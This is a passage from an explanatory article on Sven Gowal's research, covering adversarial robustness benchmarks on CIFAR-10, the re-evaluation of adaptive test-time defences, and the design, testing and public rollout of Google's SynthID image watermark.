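| CIFAR-10 only, 2020 method | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 photographs, 2020 method | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 only, CutMix and weight averaging | 87.25% | 60.07% |
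| CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated images | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| CIFAR-10 and 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |

### From 44% towards a ceiling

In the abstract of his talk, Gowal described a rise from 44% to 66%, and both figures probably came from his own work. Madry and colleagues' public leaderboard listed their network at 45.21%, and MultiTargeted lowered that to 44.03%. The 66% most likely refers to the 2020 network with extra photographs, since the generated-data paper came out in October 2021, apparently after the talk. If so, about six of the 22 points came from the 2020 study. Gowal also promised an "educated guess" about where the field was heading, but the abstract doesn't include it.

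Progress has since slowed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted curves to predict how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The curves level off at about 90%. The researchers estimated that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end AI chips, even with unlimited data.

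Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that humans would also level off near 90%. By their estimate, changes within a radius of 8/255 make roughly one in ten of the 32-by-32-pixel images stop looking like their labelled class. On that estimate, the best network was about 16 points below human performance, and the other ten points of its error came from the benchmark itself. The finding also casts doubt on an assumption in the theory behind the generated-data paper, that two realistic images within the radius of each other always belong to the same class.

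Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that researchers need better training algorithms, better network designs, and a definition of attack that excludes images whose original label no longer fits. The title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that the problem was still open that year.

### Defences that adapt to each input

Some researchers tried to get past the limits of adversarial training with adaptive test-time defences, which do extra computation on every image to clean it or adjust the network before giving an answer. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine of these defences with attacks suited to each. The paper lists Gowal as one of four equal contributors.

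The reported figures for all nine defences were too high. One had a reported robust accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10, which would have beaten Gowal's 66.10%, but it scored 33.7% in the new tests. Another fell from 51.02% to 3.7% and took 518 times as long to run as the network it was supposed to protect. Four made an already robust network weaker.

One of these four defences was mistakenly tested on mostly unaltered images. Its designers used AutoAttack to produce images meant to fool the underlying network, then checked whether the defended version resisted them. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a harmful change, and it often failed because the underlying network was already fairly robust. The defence's reported accuracy was 57.76%. In a proper test it scored 52.2%, while the network without it scored 53.9%.

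Croce and colleagues still thought the approach was promising and published recommendations for testing it. Their results give good reason to distrust any new defence that only its designers have attacked. The figures for Gowal's own networks could also fall under a future attack, but large drops are less likely because those networks have no added test-time steps that could interfere with the standard attacks.

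### Beyond tiny pixel changes

An obvious objection to all this work is that real failures rarely look like the benchmark, so a decade of research on perturbations of up to 8/255 has precisely answered a question that few users have. A medical classifier may fail because another hospital uses different equipment, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter doesn't care whether the changes are visible.

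Two studies that Gowal co-authored looked at more realistic problems. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues examined how models perform when the data in use differ from the training data. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image collections. In some tests, a feature such as colour was correlated with the right answer in training but not afterwards. In others, the models met conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as a new hospital. Several methods often beat plain training, but none was best in every case. Under new conditions, for example, pretraining on ImageNet worked best on simple synthetic images but not on tissue images from a new hospital.

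*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can recognise objects in deliberately disguised images. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Ads Safety, built 22 kinds of visible alteration, such as overlaid text, swirls and changes of artistic style, based on tricks that people had used against Google's image filters. They kept three kinds out of training and counted an answer as correct only if the model recognised the object under all three. Adversarial training at 4/255 made networks worse at this, which the team found understandable because the alterations often change an image drastically.

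These results support the objection more than they answer it. Robustness to tiny changes did not carry over to obvious ones, and Stimberg and colleagues themselves wrote that most real attacks on machine-learning models take other forms. The newer benchmarks are more realistic but still limited. For example, the obfuscation benchmark uses alterations fixed in advance, while a real adversary can keep trying new ones until one gets through.

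The small-perturbation benchmark is still useful because it defines exactly what an attacker may do, which let Croce and colleagues show that nine published claims were too high. It is also a minimum requirement for robustness, since anybody who can alter an image freely can also alter it slightly. A filter that fails at 8/255 is therefore open to attack, but passing does not guarantee that it will work when somebody pastes text over the picture.

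## Watermarking AI-generated content at Google

In August 2023, Google launched a beta version of its image watermark, SynthID, for some cloud customers who used its image generator, Imagen. In *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, Gowal and Kohli (2023) explained that they had put the mark in the pixels because anyone can crop out a visible stamp, and editing an image can remove its metadata, the descriptive data stored in the file. A watermark also has to survive edits such as text pasted over the image.

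The technical account followed in October 2025. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames across Google's services. The watermark works much like an adversarial perturbation, except that its designers also train the network that detects it.

### How a decoder finds a faint mark

SynthID-Image uses two networks. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a watermarked copy that should look the same. The decoder takes any image and returns a score that should be high if the watermark is there. It doesn't need the original image or the prompt.

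A much simpler scheme shows how a change too faint to see can still be easy to detect. It uses a grey image of 512 by 512 pixels and a secret pattern that labels a random half of the pixels +1 and the other half −1. The encoder makes every +1 pixel one brightness step lighter and every −1 pixel one step darker. The decoder multiplies each pixel's brightness by its label and adds up the results.

In an unmarked image, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. If pixels typically differ from the average brightness by 50 steps, the total will typically be about 50 × 512 = 25,600 above or below zero (512 is the square root of the number of pixels). The mark adds one step per pixel to the total, always in the same direction, which comes to 262,144, about ten times the noise. But if somebody shifts the image sideways by one pixel, the pattern no longer lines up and the total falls back to the noise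 level.

SynthID's encoder instead learns to fit a mark to each image, and the two networks train together on edited pictures. The goal is roughly this:

minimise the average of (the decoder's error on a marked image after an edit) + (its error on the same image, edited but unmarked)

The marked image must also stay within a set visual distance of the original. Training uses random edits, so it prepares the system for the average case. Adversarial training would use the worst case, which Gowal and colleagues call largely unsolved for watermarks. They required the watermark to resist attacks only from people with limited information and computing power.

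### Why Google marks finished images

The alternative is to build the watermark into the generator, so that every image it produces is already marked. Some of these methods provably cause no loss of quality, but they can cause a reduction in variety that is very hard to test for. Marking an image afterwards always alters it slightly and takes extra computing time.

Gowal and colleagues accepted these drawbacks mainly because Google has many image generators and keeps replacing them. A watermark built into a generator depends on that generator's design, so each new model or version might need its own detector. An encoder that works on finished images can serve all of them, and the payload can record which generator made the image. The team can also update the watermark or switch it off without changing the generator, and can offer it to other companies.

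Detection speed mattered too, and some built-in methods are slow because they have to run the generation process backwards to find their mark. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, because search engines and social networks may eventually check most of the images people share.

### Demands that pull against each other

A stronger mark survives more editing and can carry more information, but it's also easier to see. Gowal and colleagues judged visibility mainly by asking people, since automatic measures of image quality missed obvious flaws. During development, team members compared the original and the marked copy side by side, zooming in if they wanted, and tried to pick out the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

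The hardest images to watermark were those with few places to hide a change, such as black-and-white photographs, logos in flat colours and smooth gradients. Keeping the watermark invisible on these would weaken it on all other images, so it can be better to leave some of them unmarked. The detector then can't identify those images as AI-generated.

A longer payload is also harder to recover in full. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits. In the team's tests, it recovered 99.59% of them correctly after ordinary edits of random strength. If errors struck each bit independently, the whole message would be right only 57% of the time (0.9959^136). Errors probably cluster in badly damaged images, which would make the true figure higher. Spare bits can also repair errors, but they leave room for a shorter message, and the team tested without them. SynthID detects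 the watermark separately from reading the payload, so it can still recognise an image whose message is garbled.

Gowal and colleagues also wanted watermarking to add less than 10% to the time a user waits for an image. A higher resolution would have made the mark easier to hide, but they chose the resolution for efficiency.

They write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. An attacker might forge a mark, for instance to pass off an incriminating photograph as AI-generated. The encoder therefore ties each mark to the content of its image, so a mark copied onto another picture should fail. The team also explored keeping a database of compact numerical summaries of generated images, so that a picture would have to both carry the right payload and match a stored summary. Attackers can still remove the mark in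 some cases.

### The comparison with other watermarks

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other models, including WAM and VideoSeal from Meta, TrustMark from Adobe and InvisMark from Microsoft. To compare visual quality, they generated 1,000 images with Imagen across 25 categories and collected 10,000 ratings per model, half of them on unmarked copies. Raters saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. The team discarded the ratings of anyone who spotted fewer than 70% of the flaws in ten deliberately spoiled images. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, and StegaStamp, an older academic method, added the most.

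To test detection, they applied 30 kinds of edit, such as rotation, compression, noise and text overlays, to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Each edit ran once at a random strength and once at its most severe setting. Every model had a single threshold, set to wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the severe edits. The table shows the share of marked images that four of the models detected. Where tied scores left a small range, it gives the midpoint.

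| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| All 30, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Noise, most severe | 99.96% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Spatial, most severe | 99.97% | 76.04% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Combinations, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

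Under the severe edits, SynthID-O missed 28 marks in 10,000, while WAM, the next best, missed 1,663. Most of this lead comes from combined edits and from spatial edits such as rotation, which misalign the pattern just as the one-pixel shift does in the simple scheme. Noise did not affect detection for several of the other models.

The size of the lead deserves some caution. SynthID's designers chose the 30 edits and their strengths, and had trained their system to withstand a wide range of edits, while some of the other models may have been designed for a narrower set. They also tested the partner version, which isn't necessarily the one in Google's products. The main comparison covers ordinary editing but not deliberate attacks. This omission is noticeable because Gowal, who led the paper, had helped to show that nine defences were weaker under attack than their designers had reported.

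### False alarms and when to abstain

A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 images in a set of one million unmarked ones. At a rate of 0.001%, it would flag about 10. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many marked images the set contains. If there were also 1,000 marked images and the detector found them all, about half of its alarms would be false at the higher rate and about 1% at the lower.

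Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more damaged marks. Gowal and colleagues get around this by letting the detector abstain. The operator keeps two sets of calibration images, one unmarked and one marked, and compares the score of each new image with both. The first comparison gives a p-value, a measure of how unusual the score would be for an unmarked image:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked images)

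Suppose there are 9,999 unmarked images and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. An operator who tolerates false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images (0.001) can rule out "unmarked". A second p-value tests whether "marked" can also be ruled out, by counting the marked images that score no higher than the new one. If 600 out of 9,999 do, p is about 0.06, so the score is not unusual for a marked image and the detector can report a watermark.

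A badly compressed picture might have p-values of 0.005 and 0.003. If both limits are 0.001, the operator can't rule out either possibility, so the detector should abstain. Abstaining keeps both kinds of error within their limits but leaves some images without an answer.

The method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the calibration images have to resemble the ones that people later submit. It also needs many calibration images to reach a low false alarm rate. With 9,999 images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, or 0.01%, and a false alarm rate of 0.001% requires at least 99,999.

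### From a beta to a public detector

Google's totals have grown quickly since the paper. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 100 billion marked images and videos by May 2026. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) gives a total of more than 180 billion by October, plus 240,000 years of audio. The 2025 figure of ten billion isn't directly comparable because it counted video frames instead of whole videos.

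At this scale, a mistake in the encoder is hard to undo, because Google can't change the marks on pictures people have already downloaded. It can improve the decoder at any time, but future decoders will have to recognise every old version of the watermark, despite any weaknesses it had.

Gowal and colleagues wrote that SynthID would need to become part of a set of tools that all the major companies and governments adopt. As of October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced an invisible watermark for images but had not released one. It adopted SynthID in May 2026. The chip company Nvidia began using SynthID for video in 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement, and the South Korean internet company Kakao has adopted it too. Google DeepMind says on its *Google SynthID* page that support for Apple is coming soon. Adoption is still far from universal, and Meta runs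 a separate checker for its own images.

SynthID Detector is a website where people can upload an image, video or audio file and check it for the watermark. Google first offered it to journalists, media professionals and researchers in May 2025. On 7 October 2026, Pushmeet Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that it was open to everyone.

A positive result means that AI from one of the participating companies probably made or edited the file, but it doesn't identify the company. A negative result is less informative, because the file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have weakened the mark. The 2023 version could also answer "possibly detected", but the public site gives only two answers. Its "not detected" means the system found no confident signal, so it seems to include the uncertain cases. As Rijo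 points out, the site's documents give no accuracy rates, though they say that false alarms happen in very rare cases.

### A public service and a public key

Anyone can now use the detector by sending files to Google, but the public can't have a copy of it. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, a requirement that *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) criticised as an obstacle to checking files. Google also sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checks.

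With a public detection key, anyone could instead run the check on their own computer, as often as they liked and without trusting Google's answer. A newspaper could examine a leaked photograph without uploading it. But if Google simply published SynthID's decoder, an attacker could use it to search for image changes that produce the answer they wanted. The limits on the public service make such a search much slower.

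In standard public-key cryptography, the owner signs a message with a private key and publishes a second key that lets anyone verify signatures but not create them. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, attaches metadata signed this way. But an ordinary signature covers the exact data, so it breaks if a single bit changes or if someone saves a picture again at lower quality.

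A robust version could sign a summary of the picture instead. The summary would have to stay the same after ordinary edits and change when the content changed. It would also have to resist attackers who had the network that computes it, since everyone would need that network to run the check.

Gowal co-wrote *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), for which ML Anthology lists Jaiden Fairoze as first author and Gowal as the last of five. Fairoze and colleagues defined a watermarking scheme that would survive edits, resist forgery and let anybody check the mark. They proved that such a scheme can exist, but concluded that building some of its parts would require a major advance in deep learning.

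The results on adversarial robustness make that conclusion plausible. The record-setting CIFAR-10 network of 2024 was right only 74% of the time under attack, and a public watermark would need to be far more reliable. Space is also an obstacle, because a signature made with Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes up 512 bits, nearly four times SynthID-O's payload. Gowal and colleagues listed larger payloads and public detection among their goals for future work. Opening SynthID Detector didn't solve the problem Fairoze and colleagues described, because Google kept control of the decoder.

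### Gowal's role and public positions

Gowal led work on the image watermark. The acknowledgements in the 2023 announcement list him and Kohli as the project's leaders, and the 2025 paper marks him as a lead. He also appears first in the paper's author list, but that is weaker evidence because the core contributors are listed in random order.

He had a smaller part in SynthID-Text, which marks AI-written text by slightly shifting the model's choice of words as it writes. Sumanth Dathathri and Kohli led the project, according to Google DeepMind (2024), which thanks Gowal among many others. He was one of many co-authors of its *Nature* paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

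SynthID Bio, a family of watermarking methods for synthetic biology, shares the name, but there's no good reason to credit Gowal with it. Kohli, David Stutz, Ali Cowen-Rivers and Jeremy Ratcliff signed the September 2026 announcement. Stutz was also a core contributor to SynthID-Image.

Besides his work on watermarking, Gowal co-wrote a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, listed on his Google Research page, that applied the idea of training on generated images to medical diagnosis. Adding images from diffusion models made classifiers more robust on tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and more accurate for underrepresented groups.

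The same page doesn't list a job title for Gowal to compare with the one in Martinoli's CV. Leading the SynthID image project doesn't show that he heads a department or is in charge of robustness research at Google DeepMind.

Gowal has stated his clearest public positions on AI policy jointly with colleagues. In 2023 he and Kohli warned that image generators could help people spread false information, deliberately or by accident, and called the ability to identify AI-generated content "critical". The 2025 paper is more guarded. It acknowledges that SynthID alone will not solve misinformation, impersonation or copyright tracking, and calls for cooperation between companies and governments without proposing any particular law. Neither text discusses AI alignment or the risk of an AI catastrophe. Gowal may have discussed these subjects elsewhere, but no known statement gives his personal view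 on them or on AI regulation.
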